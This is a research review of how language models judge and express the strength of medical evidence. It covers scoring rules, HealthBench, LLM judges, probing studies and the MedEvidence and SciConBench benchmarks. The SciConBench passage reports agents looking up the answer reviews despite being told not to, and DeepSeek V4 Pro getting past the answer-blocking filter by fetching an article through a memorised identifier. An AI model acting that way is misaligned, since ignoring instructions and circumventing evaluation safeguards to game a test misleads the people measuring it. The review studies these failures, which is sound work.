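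The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, define this as a score that a model optimises on average only by reporting the true probability, and such scores can also serve as rewards in training. If the true probability is *q*, the average penalty for reporting *p* is:

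*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*.

When there are several labels, the model assigns a probability to each. The penalty for one claim is the sum of (*p* − *y*)² over all the labels, where *y* is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. Suppose the right label is "Mechanism tested", and the model gives 60% to "Outcome measured", 30% to "Mechanism tested" and 10% to "Reasoning only". Its penalty is 0.6² + (0.3 − 1)² + 0.1², or 0.86. That is slightly worse than the penalty of about 0.83 for an uninformed guess that gives all six labels equal probability.

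This score treats all wrong labels alike. In the example, moving probability from "Outcome measured" to "Reasoning only" wouldn't necessarily improve the score, even though an overclaim is more likely to mislead a patient. That is a reason to report the overclaim rate as well.

### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true, and a model gives every one of them a probability of 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives true and false claims the same score.

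A second model gives 90% to 50 of the claims, of which 45 are true, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are true. It is also perfectly calibrated, but far more useful:

| | Calibration | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 60% | Perfect | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Answers 90% or 30% | Perfect | 0.81 | 0.15 |

Real models can have the opposite problem. In Igoe and colleagues' test, half of the hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were no better than the score for always answering 50%. Their probabilities were generally too low. Researchers can correct such probabilities if they have enough known answers, but a correction that keeps the claims in the same order can't improve the AUROC.

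Even the second model might give 90% to well-tested and untested treatments alike, so the test still needs the support labels.

### How HealthBench scores answers under uncertainty

HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, most written with the help of language models. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped write the scoring criteria, which are specific to each conversation. One of HealthBench's seven themes is "responding under uncertainty", which covers whether a model hedges appropriately when information is missing or medical knowledge is unsettled.

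Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain the scoring in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, an evaluation of their own company's assistant. A grader adds up the points for all the criteria a response meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the total positive points available. Results below 0 count as 0.

In one of their examples, a doctor asks about a haemophilia patient with a bleeding joint and falling blood pressure. The assistant suggests fluids (+7) but doesn't tell the doctor to call for emergency help (−10). It also misses the +10 for calling for help early and the +8 for giving a specific dose. Its total is −3 out of a possible 25, so the response would score 0.

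In one example from the uncertainty theme, a user demands the cause of a headache but refuses to give any details. The assistant earned 5 points for hedging and another 5 for both answering the question and recommending professional advice.

HealthBench also sorts some conversations by the source of the uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas describe three categories: uncertainty that more information could reduce, uncertainty that comes only from unsettled medicine, and no uncertainty. These categories separate vague questions from open medical ones, which matters because an assistant should ask the user for more details only when the question is vague. They don't separate a treatment with conflicting trials from one with no trials. An assistant could say that either treatment "may help" and be hedging appropriately.

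A response can also make up for an overclaim by doing well on other criteria, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) calls compensatory scoring. A response that earns all 25 positive points and loses 5 for overstating the evidence still scores 80%. If no physician wrote a criterion about the evidence, the overclaim doesn't lower the score.

Farrow and colleagues showed how often this happens with medical errors in general. They used HealthBench's criteria to score original answers and copies with one planted error. The two versions most often tied, and the paired AUROC was only 0.599. The original answers may have contained errors too, but this can't explain why a planted error so often left the score unchanged.

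*Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) criticises HealthBench for relying on expert opinion. It proposes linking the benchmark's criteria to guidelines and weighting scores by GRADE ratings. These changes would bring HealthBench closer to testing whether evidence supports a claim.

### Using a model as the judge

HealthBench uses a language model to decide whether each response meets each criterion, because physicians couldn't grade so many by hand. Researchers compare the model's verdicts with physicians' using macro-F1. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it marks as "met". Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for "not met". Physicians judged 77% of HealthBench's criteria to be met, so a grader that always said "met" would agree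 with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, checked HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, on 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded. Its macro-F1 with physicians was 0.707, slightly higher than the 0.681 between physicians themselves. Med Evidence Bench's automated grader did better, scoring 0.930 against the majority vote of three physicians. It agreed with them less on whether a response had applied the evidence properly, which is the judgement closest to assigning a support label.

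The choice of judge can change a result substantially. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt meant to stop models from giving overconfident medical answers. The prompt reduced such answers by 24.7 percentage points according to GPT-5.4-nano, but by 13.1 points according to Claude Sonnet 5, which judged the same answers. Of 3,534 answers, GPT-5.4-nano alone labeled 1,147 unsafe, and Claude Sonnet 5 alone labeled 15. The judges agreed on 67% of the answers, but their kappa was only 0.19.

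Clinicians reviewed 46 of the answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged and judged all of them safe. In a separate sample, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that most of the clinicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones. Six answers are too few to show that it rarely misses unsafe answers, but both samples show that it flags many safe ones.

False alarms on this scale would make an overclaim rate almost meaningless. Suppose a judge catches every overclaim but also flags 45% of the sound answers. A model that really overclaims 5% of the time would appear to do so 48% of the time, and a model that overclaims 20% of the time would appear to do so 56% of the time. If people check a random sample of the verdicts, researchers can estimate the true rate:

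true rate = (rate the judge reports − false-alarm rate) / (share of overclaims it catches − false-alarm rate)

Agnoli and colleagues likewise corrected for the known errors of a program that checks citations. The correction is unreliable if the judge's errors vary from model to model, as GPT-5.4-nano's errors did.

It is safer to give the judge less to do. A model under test can choose its label from a fixed list, and an ordinary program can check the choice against the right answer. But a model might choose "Reasoning only" and still tell a patient that the drug works, so researchers also need to score its prose. For this, they can ask the judge only which label the wording implies, without showing it the right answer. Farrow and colleagues found a reason to restrict the judge in this way. When they told a grader to look for invented evidence, it caught 90.6% of the planted cases but also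 flagged many real studies, especially those published after its training data ended.

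## Testing what models say about evidence strength from memory

One way to test whether a model can judge the support for a claim is to show it only the claim and ask how strong the evidence is. The model then has to rely on the wording and what it learned in training. In June 2026, Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh, who works on AI in medicine at RWTH Aachen University, ran this test on 22 models for *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*.

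The collection holds 45,134 claims, of which 20,611 have one of four grades: high, moderate, low or very low. The grades come from four sources:

| Source | Graded claims | How the source's claims got their grades |
|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of randomised trials | 19,870 | A program estimated each trial's risk of bias. The best quarter became "moderate", the middle half "low" and the worst quarter "very low" |
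| Medical reversals | 395 | "High", for the apparent support before the reversal |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force, an American panel on public health programmes | 224 | The panel's finding and its strength |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | A became "high", B "moderate", C "low", and D or I "very low" |

All 22 models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They range from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and include general models, medical models and models trained to reason step by step. Each had to grade 3,093 test claims. Six gave unusable answers because they didn't follow the format or chose the same grade more than 80% of the time. The other 16 were right for a median of 22% of claims, compared with 25% for random guessing. Eight worked examples in the prompt didn't help. The rank correlation between the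 stated grades and the right ones was −0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them, so the stated grades carried almost no information.

### Reading a grade from inside the model

A model might contain information about a claim that doesn't appear in its answers. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of often thousands of numbers called activations. Tayebi Arasteh recorded the activations at the last word of each claim and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the claim's grade from them.

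The probe has a set of weights for each grade, one for every number in the list. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, which gives a score *z* for that grade. A standard formula then turns the four scores into probabilities:

probability of grade *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all four grades)

If the scores are −1 for high, 0 for moderate, 1 for low and 0 for very low, the probabilities are about 7%, 20%, 53% and 20%, and the probe predicts "low". Training on 14,425 claims with known grades adjusts the probe's weights but leaves the language model unchanged. Tayebi Arasteh used a second set of claims to choose the best layer for each model and a third to test the probe.

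The probes graded a median of 47% of the test claims correctly, and their median AUROC was 71.8, where 50 is chance. When Tayebi Arasteh shuffled the grades before training, the AUROC fell to 44.8. The study concludes that models contain information about evidence strength that their outputs don't reflect.

The comparison between 47% and 22% is weaker than it looks. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 are "low", so a program that always answered "low" would get 48.5% right and beat the typical probe. The probes could learn how common each grade was from their training data, but the models did not have this information. Their eight worked examples included two of each grade, which if anything suggested that all four were equally common. A model that always answered "low" would also have been excluded as unusable, despite scoring more than twice the median of the models kept in the analysis.

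AUROC doesn't have this problem, and a figure of 71.8 means that the activations did contain something related to the grades.

### How much of the signal is wording

The probes seem to detect mostly vocabulary. Tayebi Arasteh also trained a classifier on the words and letter sequences in each claim, giving more weight to those that are rare elsewhere in the collection. This classifier had no medical knowledge, but its AUROC was 78.9, higher than any probe's. Adding the probe's input lowered the classifier's AUROC by 5.6 points on average and didn't improve it for any of the 22 models. After controlling for the word classifier's predictions, the rank correlation between the probe's output and the correct grade was only 0.11.

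The probes scored 11.3 points higher than a classifier based on a claim's length, its hedging words and how common its words are, so they picked up more than these superficial features.

In the medical reversals, wording can reveal a claim's grade. A typical reversal entry is 130 words, while a typical claim from Trialstreamer is 22. One entry describes a trial of locked boxes for storing pesticides in Sri Lanka, reports that the boxes didn't reduce self-poisoning, and ends with "This is a reversal of lockable storage containers to reduce self-poisoning." The dataset labels this as a false claim with a high grade, even though the entry reports the trial's actual result. Reversals make up 395 of the 513 "high" claims, so a classifier could find most of that group by length or by the word "reversal".

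The 71.8 is an average of four figures, one for each grade against the rest. If the probes recognised "high" claims almost perfectly, the other three figures would average only about 62. That is close to the 59.9 the probes scored within a single source, where the writing style is constant.

The best way to rule out wording as an explanation would be to compare pairs of nearly identical claims with different evidence grades. Tayebi Arasteh planned this test, but the collection contained almost no such pairs. Someone would have to write them, like the tarvexin example about hip fractures and bone density.

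The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the highest AUROC (75.7), while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family had only 70.4. If the probes were reading medical knowledge, we would expect larger models to do better, since they usually have more of it.

A probe for evidence strength should also work on claims graded under a system it wasn't trained on. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the probes on two of the three grading systems (the reversals don't count as one) and tested them on the third, the AUROC fell to 52.0, about chance. On medical topics left out of training, the median AUROC was 58.0, with individual topics ranging from 38.7 for excessive drinking to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The very high figures came from topics where all the claims had one source, so the probe probably detected the source.

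This failure may mean that the models have no general representation of evidence strength, or that the three systems don't measure the same thing. The second explanation is at least partly true. The US Preventive Services Task Force gives a D only when it has good evidence that a service doesn't help, but this dataset labels a D "very low", while it labels the community panel's strong findings against a programme "high". A probe that read evidence strength perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on some of these claims.

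Tayebi Arasteh also tested whether the signal affects what models say. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it is writing. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the direction along which the grade increases (scaled to length 1) and *m* is the average size of the activations, the steered activations are:

*h* + *α* × *m* × *w*

The steering strength *α* ranged from −1 to 1. In six models, steering along the grade direction changed stated certainty no more than steering in random directions did. Steering often fails for other reasons, so this doesn't rule out that the models use the signal, but there is no sign that they do.

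The study suggests using a probe to flag weakly supported claims for a person to check. The typical probe sorted 70.6% of the test claims correctly into weak ("low" or "very low") and stronger ones. But 72.9% of the test claims were weak, so flagging every claim would have been right slightly more often. A word classifier also works about as well as a probe and would take less compute.

### Whether grade and truth are separate

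A probe that seems to detect evidence strength might instead be detecting whether a claim is true. Evidence strength and truth were correlated in the original collection, where most "high" claims were reversals and were therefore labeled "false". A probe's grade direction predicted truth in that collection with an AUROC of 84.2.

To separate grade from truth, Tayebi Arasteh built a set with equal numbers of true and false claims in each grade, 2,000 of each for "low" and 117 of each for "high". Most of the claims came from Evidence Inference, a collection of trial results. A true claim might be "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo", and the matching false claim replaces "increases" with "decreases". On this set, the grade direction predicted truth with an AUROC of 50.4, which is about chance. The grade and truth directions were at right angles.

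The finding is less informative than it sounds. Evidence Inference has no grades, so Tayebi Arasteh assigned "low" to its significant results by assumption. The "high" claims came from the reversals and the two task forces. A probe could therefore tell "high" from "low" by recognising the source, and it did so almost perfectly (99.9). The set was built so that a claim's source wouldn't predict its truth, and the test showed only that it didn't.

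The right angle is also weak evidence, because almost any two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in *d* dimensions is typically about 1/√*d*. With 4,096 activations, that is 1/64, which puts the angle within about a degree of 90. Models may well represent evidence strength and truth separately, but this experiment can't show it.

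### What the right answers measured

About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, so the results depend mostly on how those claims were graded. One example, which the study lightly edited, is "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces". The right answer is "very low", because a program rated the trial in the worst quarter for risk of bias. The sentence doesn't show whether the trial was well run or how it compared with thousands of others, so a model could know the answer only if it remembered the trial's methods. The study had no human participants, so nobody knows how experts would do, but they might also score close to 25%.

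The dataset's grades don't follow GRADE's rules. Raters using GRADE start randomised trials at high certainty, but no Trialstreamer claim in the dataset could have "high" as its right answer. A model that applied GRADE's starting level to a well-run trial would be marked wrong every time. Without examples, the models trailed the probes by about 40 points on the "low" and "very low" claims but beat them by 14 points on the "moderate" ones, which is what we would expect if they graded trial results leniently. They also trailed by about 51 points on the "high" claims, but the test included only 77 of these.

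A perfect score on this test wouldn't show that a model can separate mechanism-only claims from demonstrated ones. Most of the graded claims describe trial results, and the grade depends on how well researchers ran the trial. A trial that measured bone density and one that measured hip fractures could get the same grade. The reversals might have helped test this, since some of the reversed practices rested mainly on a mechanism, but the reversals received "high" by default.

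The study also didn't include any frontier models. Probing a model requires access to its activations, which companies don't usually give to outsiders, though anyone can ask a frontier model for a grade.

The grades that small and medium-sized open models assigned to a single sentence from memory were almost unrelated to the quality of the trials, which is good reason not to trust such grades. The study doesn't establish that models had information about the strength of the evidence that they left out of their answers.

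### Confidence when patient details are missing

Researchers have tested whether newer models lower their confidence when they have less information. The tests leave out information about the patient rather than studies of the treatment. A model could be good at noticing missing patient information but bad at noticing missing studies, so the results are only indirect evidence about support labels.

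Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, point out that a model's confidence can be right on average without falling when evidence is missing, so ordinary calibration doesn't capture this skill. They hid different parts of the same clinical cases, such as the physical examination or the scans, and measured how often a model reached the right diagnosis from what was left. They also asked the model beforehand how likely it was to be right. For Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, changes in stated confidence correlated only weakly with changes in actual success, at 0.25 on real emergency cases and 0.37 on exam cases. The correlations were 0.32 and 0.41 when they instead offered the model a choice between answering and seeking more information, and took the probability it gave to answering as its confidence.

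Warning a model that information might be missing has less effect than actually removing it. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical exam questions and added warnings that details might be missing. Under the strongest warning, GPT-5's average confidence fell only from 81% to 80%. The researchers treat this as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but GPT-5's confidence was reasonable, because they hadn't removed anything from the questions and it still got 84% of them right. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was overconfident, averaging about 98% confidence while getting only half its answers right.

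A second experiment replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this for only 19% of the questions and GPT-4o for 38%. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. The test is a little unfair to both models, because the information in the questions hadn't changed. The accurate response would have been that none of the options was correct, but the models couldn't choose that.

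In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) did offer that response to four newer models. They still picked a wrong option on 25% to 41% of questions from the same collection of exams, compared with 62% to 81% for the older models. Some of the improvement probably comes from the better wording and from a prompt that mentioned the extra option.

Afrasyab's main test is closer to how people use assistants. It took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A good answer would point out the gap, ask a question or hedge. Models from other companies judged how often each assistant gave a definitive answer instead:

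| Model | Definitive answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% |

When GPT-5.5 judged its own answers, its rate was only 14%. The true rates may be higher than those in the table, because doctors were mostly stricter than the model judges. On a sample of 50 answers, the four model judges accepted 66% to 84% as suitably cautious, while two independent doctors accepted 52% and 70%.

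The deletions were crude. Afrasyab checked the 33 different conversations behind that sample and found that 24 broke off mid-word, 14 were still answerable, and 7 were writing or administrative tasks rather than clinical questions. A message that breaks off mid-word obviously has something missing, so models may give fewer warnings to real patients who leave out a detail without noticing. Claude Opus 4.8 still did best, and Gemini 3.5 Flash worst, on the conversations where clinical information was actually missing.

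OpenAI's standard for health answers includes explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*. The company checks this with HealthBench, which doesn't test whether a model can assign support labels.

### What models mean by "possible" and "uncertain"

Assistants usually express doubt in words rather than numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 expressions into percentages. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others somewhat higher percentages than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

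"Possible" is also the word people disagree about most. Some take it to mean almost no chance and others about an even chance, so it is a poor word for describing an untested treatment. If an assistant writes that a supplement "possibly" prevents strokes, one reader may dismiss the idea and another may give it even odds.

How a model interprets a probability word can also depend on the claim attached to it. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models gave the same probability word a higher number when they treated the statement it described as true. The effect was much larger than in people. A model summarising a mechanism-only claim might therefore strengthen "may reduce deaths" if the mechanism sounds convincing. Petridis and colleagues presented the words without any statement, so they didn't test this.

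A separate question is whether the confidence a model expresses in words predicts when it is right. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the values people give to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings per expression. They told models to use such expressions in their answers, converted the words into numbers, and checked whether more confidently worded answers were more often correct. The wording predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school maths problems. The models tested, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, are now old.

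However, hedging didn't predict errors at all in the free-text answers about MRI scanners described earlier. Models may need explicit instructions before their hedging is informative. The values people attach to words may also be wrong for a particular model, so Duan and colleagues calculated new ones from how often each model's answers were correct when it used each expression.

Models seem to be worse at describing how much evidence supports an estimate than at describing how likely an event is. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested both by giving nine models sets of 100 numbers, each an estimate of the risk of an event such as a flood. The centre of each set indicated how likely the event was, and the numbers clustered more tightly when the simulated prediction was based on more observations. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for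 likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

The main score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether stronger phrases go with larger numbers, with a penalty for unused phrases. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the data. Telling them the centre and the number of observations directly didn't help, so they had trouble choosing the words rather than analysing the numbers.

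The difference between these two tasks resembles Keynes's distinction between probability and weight. A model with this weakness could describe a well-tested drug and an untested one in much the same way if it gave both the same chance of working.

However, the test may exaggerate the problem. The number of observations ranged from 50 to 950. For an event with a probability of about 45%, the estimates would typically be off by 7 percentage points with 50 observations and 1.6 with 950. A person might reasonably call all of these predictions fairly certain, and would then lose marks for never using "completely uncertain". When the researchers scored the phrases against the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Every case also had more evidence behind it than an untested treatment does, so the experiment can't show whether the models would describe such a treatment accurately.

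## Testing how models weigh and summarise studies they are given

An assistant that is given the relevant studies doesn't have to recall them, but it still has to work out what they show together and how far to trust them. MedEvidence and SciConBench test this skill against the conclusions of Cochrane reviews. MedEvidence supplies the studies, while SciConBench requires the model to find them.

### MedEvidence

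To build MedEvidence, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, turned findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model receives the articles behind the reviewers' finding and chooses one of five answers:

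| Right answer | What the reviewers had written |
|---|---|
| Higher, or lower | There is a difference, stated outright or with a word such as "may" |
| No difference | There is "no difference" or "no significant difference" |
| Uncertain effect | The evidence is too uncertain to judge the effect |
| Insufficient data | No study had enough data to analyse |

The team tested 25 models, all now old. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of its answers correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Without the articles, DeepSeek V3 got only 32.4% right, so it was using the evidence and not just remembering the reviews. The scoring was strict about format, and DeepSeek V3 lost at least one mark for putting the right word in bold. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they came from, and often did worse.

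Three clinicians answered 20 questions each from the same material, taking about ten minutes per question, and averaged 72%. That is higher than any model's score, but the sample is too small to show that clinicians would beat the best model on the full set.

Accuracy was lowest when the right answer was "uncertain effect", and no model did well on those questions. One was whether starting HIV treatment early, in people who also have a fungal infection, raises the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction. One study found no significant difference and another found a higher risk, and a model answered "higher". The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because there were very few cases, the reaction is hard to diagnose objectively, and the people diagnosing it knew which treatment each patient had received.

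Another question asks how daily testing compares with ten days of isolation, for pupils and staff exposed to COVID-19, in its effect on all laboratory-confirmed infections. No model got it right. The reviewers were uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the range of plausible effects was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", based on a result for infections with symptoms. This is the same kind of mistake as using data on bone density to answer a question about hip fractures.

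Models can also be too cautious about combining results. Three trials compared CPR by untrained bystanders with and without pauses for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival, so a model answered "no difference". But when reviewers pooled the trials, they found that survival was 21% higher without the pauses, with a plausible range from 1% to 46% higher. For example, suppose the three trials were equally large and each found the same 21% improvement. Each trial alone would be compatible with anything from 12% lower survival to 66% higher, but together they would make lower survival unlikely.

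### Following the sources

Polzak and colleagues also measured how often the individual articles agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of the questions correctly when every article supported the reviewers' answer, but only 41% when none did. They conclude that models struggle to evaluate the quality of evidence and to remain sceptical of results.

The gap between 92% and 41% is partly an effect of how they measured agreement. They gave DeepSeek V3 one article at a time, and counted the article as agreeing with the review if the model's answer matched the reviewers'. An article that supported the review could therefore count as disagreeing if the model misread it, and the model would then be likely to misread it again in the main test. When two clinicians repeated the exercise on 50 questions each, they agreed with the model's verdict on the article 74% of the time. Models probably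 do follow their sources too readily, but the gap exaggerates how much of the problem is due to a lack of scepticism.

The team then tried a longer prompt that told models to identify each study's design and population and to assign it a level of evidence from a table like the Oxford one. The five weakest models improved, but several of the strongest did worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. Some of the decline may be due to lost detail, because the longer prompt also made models summarise each article and answer from the summaries. Models still did better on questions with high-certainty evidence than on questions with low-certainty evidence.

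Some answers that MedEvidence marks wrong are also defensible. It uses "no difference" for any finding of "no significant difference", including findings from trials too small to rule out a worthwhile effect. The better models often confused this answer with "uncertain effect". For example, two trials of surgical drains had conflicting results on whether drains reduce fluid build-up after an operation. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", but the reviewers had pooled the trials and found no significant difference. Whether the model was wrong depends on how wide the pooled result's confidence interval was, which the benchmark's answer doesn't record.

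A model can also get full marks without saying how strong the evidence is. "The drug reduces deaths" and "the drug may reduce deaths, but the evidence is weak" both count as "lower". MedEvidence therefore tests whether models reach the reviewers' verdict, but only its "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data" questions come close to testing whether models overclaim.

### Abstracts and full papers

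Models saw only the abstract for 215 of the 329 articles. Before accepting a question, the team checked that the studies carrying most of the weight gave figures for the difference between treatments, but did not require those studies to describe the flaws that had made the reviewers uncertain. An abstract seldom mentions that a quarter of the test results were missing, so models and clinicians working from abstracts may have had no way to find out why they should doubt a result.

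Full papers contain this information, but not every model can use it. DeepSeek R1 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate with the full text, where available, than with abstracts alone. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model, was up to 24.8 points more accurate with abstracts alone, probably because it handled long documents poorly. Even the better models missed details in the text. The full paper was available for the school testing study, but DeepSeek V3 mentioned neither the missing results nor the wide range.

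Many deployed systems work only from abstracts because publishers' licences restrict access to full papers. If an assistant has read only the abstract, it should note this in its support label. An abstract usually states which outcome the researchers measured, which is enough to distinguish "Outcome measured" from "Indirect data" but not to judge how well they ran the trial.

### SciConBench

In practice, people don't usually give an assistant the right set of studies. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) presents SciConBench, which tests whether models can find the studies as well as weigh and summarise them. Each question comes from the stated objective of a Cochrane review, and the reference answer is the review's conclusion. The model searches the web and writes a paragraph in answer. By October 2026 the benchmark had 9,214 questions,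 and new ones are added monthly as Cochrane publishes reviews. The main experiment used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended.

A model with web access can look up the review. Jung reports in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that the agents did this even when told not to. The team therefore built a filter between the model and the web. It removes search results that come from Cochrane's sites, have "Cochrane" or the review's name in the title, or were published after the review. It also blocks any page whose text contains "Cochrane" or the review's title.

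In a check of 150 search results and pages, the filter had removed every copy of the reviews but missed a few indirect leaks, such as news stories. DeepSeek V4 Pro also bypassed the filter by using a review's memorised identification number to fetch the article from a database. The team has since blocked this method.

To score an answer, a program splits both the answer and the reference into single facts. A judging model, GPT-5.4-mini, then labels each fact in the answer as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. Precision measures how well the review supports the answer:

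precision = (share of facts supported) × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

Recall is the share of the reference facts that the answer covers, and factual F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer contains 20 facts, and the review supports 9 of them and contradicts 1. The answer also covers 4 of the 10 facts in the reference. Precision is 0.45 × 0.95, or about 0.43, recall is 0.40, and F1 is about 0.41.

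With the filter on, the best score in the main experiment was 0.337, from OpenAI's o3-deep-research. Blocking the answers removed most of the benefit of searching:

| Model | No web access | Open web | Web with answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | Not tested | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

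The filter may have caused some of the loss by blocking useful pages, since many good papers mention Cochrane, but in the team's check it rarely removed anything harmless. More surprisingly, GPT-5.1 did slightly better from memory than with a filtered web search. The reviews were too recent for it to have memorised, so its score must have come from older knowledge of the subject and from statements that fit almost any review. The prompt asked models to describe the limits of the evidence and what further research would help, and Cochrane reviews often end with the same points.

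Newer models have made progress. The SciConBench dashboard tests the latest model from each of seven labs every month, on a fixed core set of questions and on new reviews. In the September 2026 results, which cover 185 reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411. The next best, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 0.324, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.312. Because the reviews differ, the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 isn't an exact measure of improvement.

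### What the score misses

In o3-deep-research's filtered answers, the review supported 45% of the facts, contradicted 6%, and did neither for the other 49%. Some of that 49% may be wrong, but some may be true statements that the reviewers had no reason to include. F1 treats both the same way, so an F1 of 0.41 doesn't mean that 59% of what the model wrote was false.

F1 also depends on how much a model writes. The reference conclusions contain about 10 or 11 facts on average, while GPT-5.1's filtered answers contained 53. The judge checks precision against the review's full abstract and plain-language summary, which contain more than the conclusion but are too short to contain more than a few of those 53 facts. In the September results, Claude Opus 5.5 covered more of the reference facts than any other model (48%) and had the lowest precision (0.264). A reader who wanted completeness might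 prefer its answers to those of a model with a higher F1.

Nobody knows what score a human expert would get. Jung and colleagues submitted the reviews' own conclusions as answers, and these scored 0.95. This shows that the scoring method works when the answer and the reference are the same text, but a second team of experts, writing independently, would mention different facts and score lower. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap between 0.41 and 0.95 comes from bad answers and how much from legitimate differences in which facts to mention.

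Conversely, F1 can understate a serious mistake because it counts every fact equally. If an answer has 30 facts, 15 of them supported, and one supported fact is changed to contradict the review, precision falls only from 0.50 to 0.45, even if that fact was whether the treatment saves lives.

The team read the logs of 20 randomly chosen runs. The model made errors when combining the evidence in 18 of them, and chose or retrieved sources badly in 6. Some models overclaimed, turning "insufficient" or "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that the treatment works, even after retrieving the review that said otherwise. Some gave precise effect sizes that weren't in any source they had retrieved. Twenty logs are too few to estimate how common each error is, but they suggest that better search alone won't fix them.

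One of their examples is almost exactly the mistake a support label should prevent. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" shows the DASH diet, which is designed to lower blood pressure, reduces both heart disease and its risk factors. But the Cochrane review found inconclusive evidence, of low to very low certainty, about the diet's effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths, for which blood pressure is only a surrogate.

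### Auditing tools that people already use

Jung and colleagues put the same 268 questions to Google AI Overview and AI Mode, which are part of Google's search engine, and to OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians. All three could find the Cochrane reviews because the team had no filter to block them.

| Service | Factual F1 | Reference facts covered | Facts that contradict the review | Answers with at least one contradiction |
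|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.52 | 52% | 3.0% | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.38 | 34% | 5.5% | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.36 | 35% | 6.2% | 59.0% |

The last two columns are based on the same errors but give very different impressions. OpenEvidence's answers contained about 28 facts on average. If each fact had an independent 3% chance of contradicting the review, about 57% of such answers would contain at least one contradiction. So an answer in the half with a contradiction can still be mostly right. Whether it would mislead a patient depends on which fact is wrong, and the audit didn't measure that.

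The contradiction rates also depend on the judging model. On a sample of facts, it agreed with each of two doctors about 70% of the time, about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. That is respectable for a hard task, but small errors matter when only 3% of facts count as contradictions. If the judge wrongly flagged 1.5% of all facts, half of OpenEvidence's contradictions would be false alarms.

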